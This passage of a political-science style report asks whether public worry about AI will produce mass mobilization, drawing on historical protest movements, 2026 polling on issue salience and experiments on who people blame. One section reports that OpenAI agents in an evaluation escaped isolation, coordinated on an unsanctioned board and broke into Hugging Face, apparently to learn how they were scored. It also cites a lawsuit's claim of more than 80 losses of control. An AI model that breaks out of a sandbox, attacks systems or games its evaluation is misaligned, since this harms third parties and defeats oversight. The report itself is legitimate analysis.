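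The European Union (EU) also gave opponents several governments to lobby, and those governments disagreed. Early in 1997 the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved a GM maize although most member states objected. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block further approvals until the EU had stricter rules for labeling and tracing GM products. Together they held 30 of the 87 votes in the council of national ministers, where 26 were enough to deny an application the majority it needed. The Commission could legally have approved crops anyway, as it had the maize, but it stopped trying. The EU approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004, although no law declared a moratorium. The United States, Canada and Argentina brought a case to the World Trade Organization, where a panel ruled in 2006 that a de facto moratorium had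 existed and had caused undue delay.

The movement won this without evidence that any approved GM food had made people ill. In the best-known warning, Arpad Pusztai, a scientist in Scotland, said on television in 1998 that GM potatoes had harmed rats. Reviewers for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, found the experiment flawed, but by then the public had seen scientists disagreeing about GM food.

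In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed hundreds of studies and found no substantiated evidence that GM foods were less safe to eat than other foods. Mark Lynas, a British writer who had helped destroy GM crops in the 1990s, publicly apologized in 2013 and said he had ignored the science. Defenders of the anti-GM movement point out that health was only one of its concerns. Large British field trials published in 2003 found fewer weeds and insects, and so less food for birds, in fields of GM beet and rapeseed than in conventional ones, but the reverse for maize. Many farmers also objected to depending on one company for their seed, a concern that safety studies cannot resolve.

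### What made early mobilization possible

| | Nuclear freeze | Nuclear power | GM crops in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Reagan administration | Utilities and the governments that licensed them | Monsanto and the European Commission |
| Object or site | New missiles | Reactor sites | Soybean shipments, test fields, supermarket food |
| Remedy demanded | A halt by both superpowers | Canceling or closing reactors | Labels, bans or a moratorium |
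| Existing organizations | Peace groups, churches, unions | Residents' and environmental groups | Environmental groups, farmers' unions |
| Who disagreed in public | Senators and arms-control experts | Engineers and regulators | National governments and scientists |

In all three cases the feared disaster lay in the future, but people could oppose something that was already there. A winegrower in Wyhl could object to a cooling tower next to the vineyard without calculating the odds of a meltdown. Some protesters were therefore defending the landscape, their livelihoods or a principle, so fewer people were acting on the risk of catastrophe than the size of the crowds suggests.

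Most supporters had to do little more than vote for a nuclear freeze or choose another brand of tomato paste. Support for the freeze collapsed when pollsters mentioned a drawback. Real events such as Hiroshima and mad cow disease also helped people imagine disasters that had not happened.

These cases refute the claim that people never mobilize before a disaster. They cannot show how often people do, or which of the shared features mattered, because all three are famous for having drawn a movement. Suppose 30 technologies frighten experts and all of them have a visible adversary, but only three produce mass protest. Someone who studied only those three might conclude that the adversary caused the protest, although the other 27 technologies had one too.

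One of the missing cases dates from 2011, when two laboratories revealed that they had altered a deadly bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. No mass movement followed, even though scientists argued publicly about whether this could start a pandemic, the laboratories were publicly identified, and a ban on such experiments would have placed little burden on the public. The case had most of the features in the table, but it lacked large organizations ready to take up the cause and an object that ordinary people encountered in their daily lives. This suggests that those two features may matter most, though one case is not enough to establish it.

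Comparisons that keep the technology the same are more informative. Americans ate Monsanto's soybeans for years with little protest. Europeans with diabetes had been injecting insulin from genetically engineered bacteria since the 1980s, and few people campaigned against it, probably because patients could see what they gained. The amount of protest also did not match the size of the danger. The world's nuclear stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, when the freeze campaign was already fading.

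## How much AI matters to voters

In the fall of 2026, most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but only about 1 percent named it as their most important issue. Its issue salience was therefore low, meaning that people gave it little weight compared with other issues, especially when they voted. Of the five conditions for mobilization in premise 1, AI most clearly failed in 2026 to meet the requirement that an issue rank high among people's concerns.

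### What Americans think of AI

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults conducted on September 24–28, 2026, by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. In the survey, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) said it was developing too fast. *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Fortune, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

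In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 57 percent called AI bad for society and 42 percent called it good, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). In a June survey by the Pew Research Center, 40 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 16 percent a positive one, according to Landymore's *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (2026). But 44 percent of Pew's respondents gave neither answer, compared with 1 percent in the October poll. Among those who took a side, 71 percent were negative in Pew's survey and 58 percent in the October poll. The difference between 40 and 57 percent therefore does not show that opinion worsened over the summer.

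Most voters also oppose building "superintelligent" AI, the technology most often linked to catastrophe. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September, defining superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 percent opposed companies building it and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

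People who dislike AI still use it. Pew found that 49 percent of adults used chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024. Adults under 30 were the most likely both to use chatbots (66 percent) and to expect AI to harm society (48 percent). A consumer boycott like the one against GM food looks unlikely because many people find chatbots useful.

### How pollsters measure salience

One method is to ask an open question. Gallup (2026) phones a random sample of adults (1,200 in July) and asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People may name more than one problem, so the percentages can add up to more than 100. Because the interviewer suggests no answers, the responses show what is already on people's minds. But the question misses issues that people care about and do not think of first.

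In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* for September 2026, 30 percent of respondents named the government or poor leadership, 13 percent the high cost of living, and 1 percent the advancement of computers or technology. That last category is broader than AI, but 1 percent is still several times the share that mentioned automation or technology in the 2016 election survey Wu used.

AP-NORC's *2026* (2025) reports answers to a similar question about the public's priorities for the coming year. In December 2025, AI was not among the ten most common answers, the tenth of which was taxes, at 13 percent. The share naming their own finances or the cost of living rose from 6 percent in December 2023 to 18 percent, though part of that rise may come from people using different words for the same concern, because mentions of inflation fell from 30 to 17 percent.

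Few voters pick AI when pollsters ask them to choose from a list of issues. In June 2026, Echelon Insights asked 1,012 likely voters to choose their top two issues from 16 listed in random order (*June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline*, 2026). AI was the biggest issue for 1 percent and the second biggest for 3 percent, compared with 29 and 17 percent for the cost of living. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI came last of 13 issues in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. The poll's sponsor had no obvious interest in making AI look unimportant, because it was a new organization launched by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had worked to defeat.

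AI is also rising on these lists. In a January survey of 8,559 people, Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues but found that its importance had grown more than any other issue's over the past year. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports Blue Rose polling in which AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. AI could outrank abortion and still be a low priority for most voters, since only 2 percent of respondents in Echelon's survey chose abortion as one of their top two issues.

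A third method, asking people directly whether an issue affected their vote, gives much higher figures. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites exit polls from the November 2026 midterms in which a majority called AI data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) adds that they were not the most crucial issue. Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) reports that AI came last, at 1 percent, when the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes. The same respondents put AI companies and data centers among the industries they wanted the Democrats to crack down on.

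The highest figure comes from a question that is easy to agree with. Harbath, in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, reports that 81 percent of voters thought it essential or important for presidential candidates in 2028 to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Someone who cares only about jobs would say yes, and saying yes does not require giving anything up.

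| Question | Poll | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem, no list | Gallup, September 2026 | 1% (all computer technology) |
| Biggest issue, from a list of 16 | Echelon Insights, June 2026 | 1% |
| Most important issue facing the country | NBC News, October 2026 | 3% (AI data centers) |
| What drove your vote | Cygnal, November 2026 | 1% |
| Whether data centers were a factor in your vote | Exit polls, November 2026 | Over half said a major factor or more |
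| Whether candidates need a plan for AI and jobs | Harbath | 81% said essential or important |

These results are compatible, because a voter can call ten issues major factors but name only one as the most important. Questions that force a choice are the better guide to an election, since voters also have to choose on a ballot, but they understate issues that many people rank fourth or fifth. Reason, which reports the NBC figure, argues that 3 percent is a lot for an issue that nobody would have named in 2024. It also points out that voters dislike data centers mainly because they expect the centers to raise electricity prices, so some people who answered "cost of living" may have been partly angry about AI.

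### How 80 percent support can be worth no votes

*Measuring issue importance for political parties using LLMs* separates salience from the looser idea of importance by treating salience as a weight. To predict a choice, we multiply each option's score on an issue by the issue's weight. Suppose a voter scores two candidates from 0 to 10 on each issue, and gives prices a weight of 30 and AI a weight of 1. A candidate who scores one point higher on prices leads by 30 points. The rival can make up at most 10 of those points on AI, by scoring 10 to the other candidate's 0.

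The same thing can happen across an electorate. Suppose 800 of 1,000 voters favor a law restricting AI, and one candidate supports the law while the other opposes it. Only 8 of the 800 (1 percent) would choose a candidate over this issue, but 20 of the 200 opponents (10 percent) would, perhaps because they work in the industry. If half of the 8 and half of the 20 already preferred the candidate who agrees with them, the candidate who supports the law gains 4 votes and loses 10, a net loss of 6 even though 80 percent of voters favor the law.

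Even voters who care a great deal about AI can vote on the issue only if they see a difference between the candidates. In the AP-NORC survey, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21 percent trusted the Republicans more. The 39 percent who trusted neither party to do a good job have no obvious way to vote on it.

Like the risks of AI, threats to democracy are abstract and partly in the future. Yet PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about three in ten midterm voters surveyed by the Associated Press named the state of democracy as the country's most important issue, second only to the economy at about four in ten. Abstractness alone therefore cannot explain why AI ranks so low. One likely reason for the difference is that each party had spent years accusing the other of endangering democracy, which gave voters a visible opponent to vote against. Neither party had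 made similar accusations about AI.

Politicians also had little reason to expect rewards for acting. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Of these staff, 93 percent named inflation and the cost of living, and 6 percent named AI or data centers. Culpepper argued that business does best when politicians think voters are not watching. If so, AI companies were fairly safe that spring.

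AI's low priority among voters limits the issue's effect on election results more than it limits organizing. One percent of voters in a national election is still more than a million people, and a movement can do a lot with a million committed people.

### Jobs, bills and catastrophe

Most of these polls ask about AI as a whole, but people have different worries about it. In the AP-NORC survey, adults were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. Respondents could rate both as very important, so the results do not show which worry is stronger.

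Interviews suggest that many people worry most about their jobs. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was that self-driving trucks would take jobs, including his own. He also brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots try to kill everybody, and said he could do nothing to control where AI was going. Mills reports that Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard from young union members in Michigan who feared that AI would eliminate the careers they were just starting.

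Pollsters' lists of issues let voters express some worries about AI under other headings. Someone afraid of losing a job to AI can choose "jobs and the economy", which was the biggest issue for 10 percent of Echelon's respondents, and someone angry about a data center's effect on electricity bills can choose the cost of living. People afraid that AI will escape human control have few options besides "artificial intelligence" and perhaps "national security". So the 1 percent who chose AI probably includes most of the people who put AI catastrophe first, along with others who were thinking about work, schools or deepfakes. The share of voters whose top issue is AI catastrophic risk is therefore likely to be below 1 percent.

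Money worries may help keep AI low on voters' list of priorities. The Argument's *Is caring about democracy a luxury belief?* describes polling in which the poorest respondents were 23 percentage points more likely than the wealthiest to put the cost of living among their top two issues, while the wealthiest were 14 points more likely to choose democracy. If fear of an AI catastrophe follows the same pattern, the people most likely to prioritize it will be those who can afford to donate, but a campaign that depends on them will struggle to win over voters who are short of money.

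### How long attention lasts

How much an issue matters to voters can change quickly. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first, only experts and interest groups care about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public and makes people eager to solve it. In the third stage, they realize what a solution would require, including sacrifices of their own. Interest then declines as people grow discouraged, frightened or bored and another issue takes over. Finally, the problem gets only occasional attention, though laws and agencies created during the second stage may go on working.

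Downs thought an issue was likely to go through this cycle if most people did not suffer much from it, if a majority or a powerful minority benefited from what caused it, and if it was no longer exciting to watch. AI catastrophic risk meets the first two conditions, since the harm has not happened and half of adults use the products of the companies that might cause it. It may not meet the third, because new systems and incidents keep the subject in the news.

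Downs expected interest in pollution to fade more slowly than interest in most issues, partly because people could see pollution and partly because they could blame a small group of rich and powerful "villains". Voters can also blame a small, powerful group for the catastrophic risk from AI, but they can't see the risk as they could see pollution.

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. He compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that their effect on Congress depended heavily on whether organized groups were ready to use them. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, environmental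 groups could push for an oil pollution law that had been stuck in Congress for years, and it passed in 1990. No comparable movement formed around hurricanes, although they did far more damage.

### The Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. That November, in a story on California's lawsuit over the attack, the Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot".

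The break-in fits much of Birkland's definition because it was sudden and unusual and suggested that worse could happen. But the direct victim was a technology company whose website most people had never used. The attack produced no television footage like that of Santa Barbara's blackened beaches, and nobody had to leave home, as people did after Three Mile Island. Anyone explaining why the attack was alarming also had to explain what an AI agent is and why someone would isolate one.

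In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The resignation more closely resembled those of the General Electric engineers over nuclear power than a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because it did no harm and revealed no accident. But a named person quitting a job is a simpler story than a break-in by software. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported that public attention to AI risk surged afterwards.

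Gallup asks people each month to name the country's most important problem, so its results show whether either event changed the answers. The table gives the percentage who named each problem in 2026, with an asterisk for anything below 0.5%.

| Problem | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers or technology | * | * | 1 | * | * | * | 1 | 1 |
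| War in the Middle East | * | 5 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| High cost of living | 8 | 10 | 11 | 15 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 13 |

Mentions of technology rose from less than half a percent in July to 1 percent in August, after the break-in. That rise could easily be chance. It amounts to perhaps half a dozen people or more in a sample the size of July's, and the figure had already been 1 percent in April. September's figure is weak evidence about Coxon, because Gallup began those interviews on September 1 and may have done many of them before the resignation.

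Answers to the question do change after large events. Mentions of war in the Middle East rose from almost nothing to 8 percent within two months after the war with Iran began at the end of February, then fell to 3 percent by July before rising again. During the financial crisis, the share naming an economic problem rose from 60 percent in early September 2008, just before Lehman Brothers failed, to 86 percent the following February. If the break-in had alarmed the public on anything like that scale, Gallup would have detected it.

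Comparisons between polls from before and after Coxon's resignation are unreliable. Half of the registered voters in the September poll for Bores's organization said AI was moving too fast, and 64 percent of adults told AP-NORC the same at the end of the month. The two polls had different samples and sponsors, and probably different questions, so most of the gap may have nothing to do with events in between.

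Interest in AI risk outlasted the first headlines and continued for weeks, but the issue carried little weight in the November election. On October 8 the Associated Press was still describing loss of human control as an increasingly pressing concern and reporting that leaders of AI companies wanted to slow down. When Cygnal asked people after the election what had driven their votes, AI was at the bottom. It is too early to say whether the decline in public interest that Downs described has begun, because the subject is still making news and four months is a short time to judge a cycle.

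Lack of attention was probably not the main obstacle anyway. In June, before the break-in, 48 percent of 1,033 registered voters had recently heard "a lot" about AI, compared with 36 percent for health care costs (Narrative Strategies, 2026). Yet in Echelon's poll the same month, four times as many people chose health care as chose AI when asked for the country's biggest issue. Voters already have medical bills, and they are used to hearing candidates promise to reduce them.

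Polls taken before a disaster may also poorly predict how people would respond to one. In a discussion published by The Argument, its political data director, Lakshya Jain, recalled that polls had shown ending *Roe v. Wade* to be unpopular, but that how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 became clear only after the Supreme Court did it. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, another participant, worried that it would take a crisis to make AI salient. Such a crisis would do serious harm before anyone learned how voters respond, and if it were an irreversible loss of control, their response would come too late.

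## Who the public holds responsible for AI

Few Americans could name a company that makes welding robots. The most capable AI systems come from a handful of companies. At least one of their products, ChatGPT, is a household name, and their leaders give interviews about how dangerous the technology could be. The public therefore seems to have visible companies and people to blame for AI's harms, which it lacked with robots. Ipsos' *What Americans agree on about AI* predicts that if a few large companies cause widespread job losses, the existing distrust of elites will grow.

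People who are angry about AI can blame several different targets. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, people could have blamed the agents, the company, its chief executive Sam Altman, or the governments that had allowed such tests. In other cases, they could blame the user who gave the AI its instructions, or a rival country whose progress makes American companies hurry. Most experiments on the subject have tested whether people blame the machine instead of the people behind it.

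### Discrimination by algorithm

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, ran eight studies on bias against women in hiring. They based the first on software that Amazon developed and then scrapped, which had marked down résumés that mentioned, for example, a women's chess club. In that study, 240 Americans read about either a human-resources specialist or an algorithm that discriminated against women when rating résumés. Later studies included a roughly representative British sample and more than 150 employees of Norwegian technology firms. *We're More Comfortable With Discrimination When It Is Done By Algorithms* puts the total at more than 3,900 participants.

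Bigman and colleagues found that participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less inclined to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. The researchers think this is because people do not believe software can be prejudiced. Norwegian tech workers who reported knowing more about AI were still less outraged by the algorithm. The researchers suggest that this could weaken collective action against discrimination.

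Participants were more outraged, however, when they learned that the programmers were men at a company known for sexist practices. So people's reactions to an algorithm can depend on who made it, at least when someone tells them.

Later work casts doubt on the explanation. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies, with 1,252 participants, in which people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. If people disagree this much about whether software can be prejudiced, the outrage deficit may depend on how researchers describe the software.

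Even a solid finding about discrimination might not apply to catastrophes. Discrimination offends people largely because of the motive behind it, whereas people blamed Union Oil for the Santa Barbara spill without thinking the company had intended the harm. There is also some evidence that people judge machines less harshly than humans for unfairness but more harshly for physical harm.

### Dividing blame among the user, the company and the AI

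Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, used a story closer to what AI safety researchers fear, in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts and people lose money. In one of five studies, about 160 British and American participants each read one of three versions of the story and rated from 0 to 100 how much the user and the AI were to blame.

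| What happened | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI decided to seek power, and chose hacking to get money | 49.4 | 73.2 |

People blamed whoever decided on the hacking. They put no additional blame on the AI when it also chose its own goal, even though that scenario involves the kind of power-seeking that could lead to a loss of human control.

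Participants in this study had no chance to blame the company that built the AI. Another of the studies added the developer to the first two versions. In one, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer never ran the tests. Participants considered the developer a major cause of the loss in both cases and gave it about the same rating. Adding the developer lowered the ratings for the user but hardly changed those for the AI.

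They could do so because each rating was separate. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead had 199 Americans act as jurors and divide 100 points of fault among the victim, the user, the company that ran the AI, and the AI itself. There were four cases, including one in which an AI agent deletes a business's files, and each juror judged two. About 36 percent gave the AI some fault in at least one case.

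The researchers then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the points again. Three jurors in a case about a leaked manuscript had each given 10 points to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. The table shows their new answers.

| | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror A | 10 | 55 | 35 |
| Juror B | 12 | 47 | 41 |
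| Juror C | 25 | 30 | 45 |

Juror A moved all of the AI's share of the blame to the company. Juror B divided it among the other parties in proportion to the blame they already had, and Juror C blamed the company less than before. Of the answers that had blamed the AI, 73 percent shifted some of its share to the victim or the user, rather than all of it to the company, where one could argue it belongs. The figure is 27 percent if we count only shifts larger than a proportional division like Juror B's would produce.

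Some companies may therefore escape part of the blame when their AI seems to act by itself. One juror gave the file-deleting agent 65 percent of the fault and declined to blame the company separately because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". But most jurors at first blamed only people and companies. Voters also don't have to assign shares of blame that add up to 100 percent, so their reactions may be closer to Carro and Lagnado's results.

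Both experiments told participants exactly what each party had done. Outside experiments, people learn about an incident from headlines, which may not mention the developer's decisions. In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) examined public statements by influential technology commentators and found that they attribute agency to AI while obscuring its developers' role. "AI will take your job", for example, leaves out both the employer who decides on the layoff and the company that sells the software. The researchers also criticize the commentators for implying that AI affects everyone equally, and for talking about the future in ways that leave less room for democratic control.

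Garibay-Petersen and colleagues studied what commentators say but not what audiences conclude from it. Some of the commentators' language is also accurate. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without anyone telling them to. Reports need to include this to explain why the incident was alarming, but it is a problem when they stop there.

### How California's lawsuit made the break-in OpenAI's fault

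On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the Attorney General's Office dismisses "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state's lawyers asked what OpenAI knew and chose to do, whereas investigators of the attack had asked what the agents were trying to do.

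A plaintiff has to name a defendant, describe what the defendant did wrong and ask for a remedy. California is suing OpenAI's foundation and its main company. It alleges that they tested models they knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled the public by promising that such tests were strictly controlled. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to end the danger and pay penalties.

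The complaint also makes the attack look less like a freak accident, because California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In Felstiner and colleagues' terms, the state is naming an injury to the public as well as to Hugging Face, then blaming a company for it and making a claim.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, was blunter at a press conference, saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wall Street Journal). OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). That may be true, but each lender could have said the same in 2008.

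Florida had gone further in June, when its Attorney General's Office accused Altman personally, along with OpenAI, of hiding ChatGPT's risks and marketing it to children. Officials in a Democratic state and a Republican state had blamed the same company within six months. Both attorneys general are elected, so they presumably thought voters would approve, but a lawsuit is better evidence of whom officials blame than of whom the public blames.

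### Blame for a harm and blame for a risk

Most evidence that people hold AI companies responsible concerns harm that has already happened. Carro and Lagnado's participants judged a developer after the money was lost. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, describes a January 2026 survey in which most Americans supported penalizing AI companies for harms. The institute had publicly opposed federal attempts to override state AI laws, so it had an interest in that result, though it says it worded the questions neutrally.

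Preventing an AI catastrophe requires people to object when a company has created a risk but not yet caused harm. A risk alone is harder to get angry about. A drunk driver who gets home safely has taken the same risk as one who kills a pedestrian, but few people will hear about it. To learn how much of this applies to AI, researchers could give two groups a story about a developer that skips its safety tests, with the AI hacking a bank in only one group's version.

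American negligence law makes a similar distinction. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a claim generally requires an injury, so the risk of future harm usually isn't enough to win damages. But courts can use laws on unfair competition and public nuisance to order a company to stop doing something dangerous before it injures anyone.

The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on November 12, four days before California sued. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) accuses the companies of building systems they cannot control. It begins with the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, but its main accusation is that the companies are creating a danger to everyone.

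The groups draw much of their evidence from the defendants' own statements. They quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25 percent chance that things will go "really, really badly". They also cite Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

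In earlier cases where people feared a disaster, those responsible usually denied the danger. Monsanto, for example, maintained that its genetically modified soybeans were safe. AI companies, by contrast, have done much to persuade the public that a risk exists and that they are creating it. Anyone who believes the risk estimate given by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has a reason to blame the company even before anything goes wrong.

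### Adversaries who agree with their critics

Frankness about the risks may also protect the companies from blame. By October 2026 several of their leaders were saying that they wanted to slow down. Barmann reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported a comprehensive AI bill that Congress had not passed, and OpenAI responded to California's suit by promising to work on industry-wide safety standards. A worried voter may see Amodei as an ally who needs the government's help, or as someone who could stop building the technology but doesn't. Activists in Gary had the same trouble holding US Steel responsible.

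Lawsuits help critics here because a defendant has to answer them. It is harder for OpenAI to agree that it broke the law than to agree with Bonta that AI is risky.

Many people also find the companies' products useful, so politicians risk alienating voters by attacking the companies, as they would have by attacking robots. People can also blame users, as Nguyen and colleagues' jurors did.

For *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians who they expected to win and lose from AI. They asked about prices, product quality and jobs, including whether AI would help workers or replace them. They then used a statistical method to group people by their pattern of answers and found four groups, according to Dolan (2026) in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*. One group was optimistic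 about almost everything, while a significant part of the public saw AI as a threat that would harm consumers and replace workers.

People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay job losses, while optimists preferred helping workers adapt. The threatened group tended to think that businesses would replace workers simply to save money, so they may resent their employer rather than the company that built the AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports a Bentley-Gallup finding that 79 percent of Americans do not trust companies to use AI responsibly. This finding is also ambiguous, because respondents could have been thinking of companies that use AI, such as an insurer that uses it to reject claims, rather than those that build it.

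Borwein and colleagues found that these beliefs already followed party lines, and concluded that politicians could easily exploit them. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports that two in three of the 1,330 respondents to a 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey thought the government had done too little to rein in AI. Democrats, independents and Republicans held this view at roughly equal rates. Both findings can be right, because people may agree that the government should do more and still disagree about whether to protect existing jobs or pay for retraining.

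The Annenberg result also makes it plausible that the public would blame the government. Voters punished American presidents for jobs lost to China, and they could do the same over AI.

### China as the opponent to beat

President Trump offers voters a different adversary, China. He presents AI as a race in which the danger is that China will win. In early November 2026, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

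Blaming China for lost factory jobs led people to support restrictions on imports. Voters were also slightly more willing to restrict robots when the robots were foreign. But the best-known AI companies are American, and seeing China as a rival in AI makes people less willing to restrict them, because restrictions seem to help China. The nuclear freeze likewise lost most of its support when pollsters said it might help the Soviets.

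It is unclear how many people accept Trump's account. Neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Carro and Lagnado gave participants the option of blaming a rival country. Someone can also distrust OpenAI and still want it to beat its Chinese competitors.

The history of social media suggests that a company's unpopularity may not lead to much political action. Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026) claims that Americans had disliked social media for ten years without any "meaningful political action". That is an exaggeration, because states including Utah and Florida have passed laws restricting children's accounts. Still, Facebook had a famous founder, a bad reputation and many users who kept logging in, but it never provoked a mass movement on the scale of Earth Day or the nuclear freeze.

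## Whether warnings about AI lead people to act

Groups that want stricter control of AI warn people about what the technology might do, hoping to turn public unease into political action. Such warnings can change opinions, at least for a while. There is less evidence that they lead people to act, and most of it comes from surveys that asked people what they would do.

### Three petitions on Change.org

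*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that offered people a real political act, signing a petition. The survey covered 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy between October 10 and November 4, 2024. A control group read no message, and everyone else read one of three statements about AI and automation by an invented politician. The optimistic statement predicted new jobs and higher productivity, and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain, described both possibilities and promised both kinds of policy. Participants then said whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements.

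In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition. The pessimistic petition was chosen by 17 percent, the balanced one by 16 percent and the optimistic one by 12 percent. The table shows how many percentage points each message added or subtracted.

| Message | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
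| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 |

The paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", is misleading about warnings. Willingness to sign fell among people who read the optimistic or balanced message. The pessimistic message, the only pure warning, had no statistically significant effect. Its true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of nearly 2 points to a rise of about 3.

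The warning may have had little effect because most people already believed it. In the control group, 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. People over 65 became 6.7 points more willing to sign after reading the pessimistic message, but the researchers examined many subgroups, so this could be due to chance.

The balanced message made people more likely to want government action but less likely to say they would sign anything. An opinion poll alone would therefore have made the message look successful. Willingness to sign fell mostly among people who had expressed no clear view of AI beforehand. Perhaps hearing that the future was uncertain gave them a reason to wait. In the health care experiment described earlier, an account stressing complexity also seemed to weaken people's intentions to act.

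### From saying yes to signing

Almost 43 percent of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 percent did. Roughly 340 of the 4,900 people who said yes signed it, or one in fourteen.

Inconvenience probably explains part of the gap. The polling company allowed the researchers to show the link only at the end of the survey, and people then had to go to another website and sign publicly. The researchers had added about 30 fake signatures to each petition to ease worries about being identified, but some people may still have worried. But signing is usually harder outside a survey, because people first have to find the petition. Battiston and colleagues calculate that the same signing rate across the US population would produce 6.8 million signatures. To get that many, a campaign would have to show every adult a link just after they had spent several minutes thinking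 about AI.

The researchers could not tell which message each signer had read, so the table shows effects only on what people said they would do. Even if they had known, there would have been too few signatures to compare. Each message group would have produced about 80, and if signatures had fallen in proportion to willingness, the group would have lost about six.

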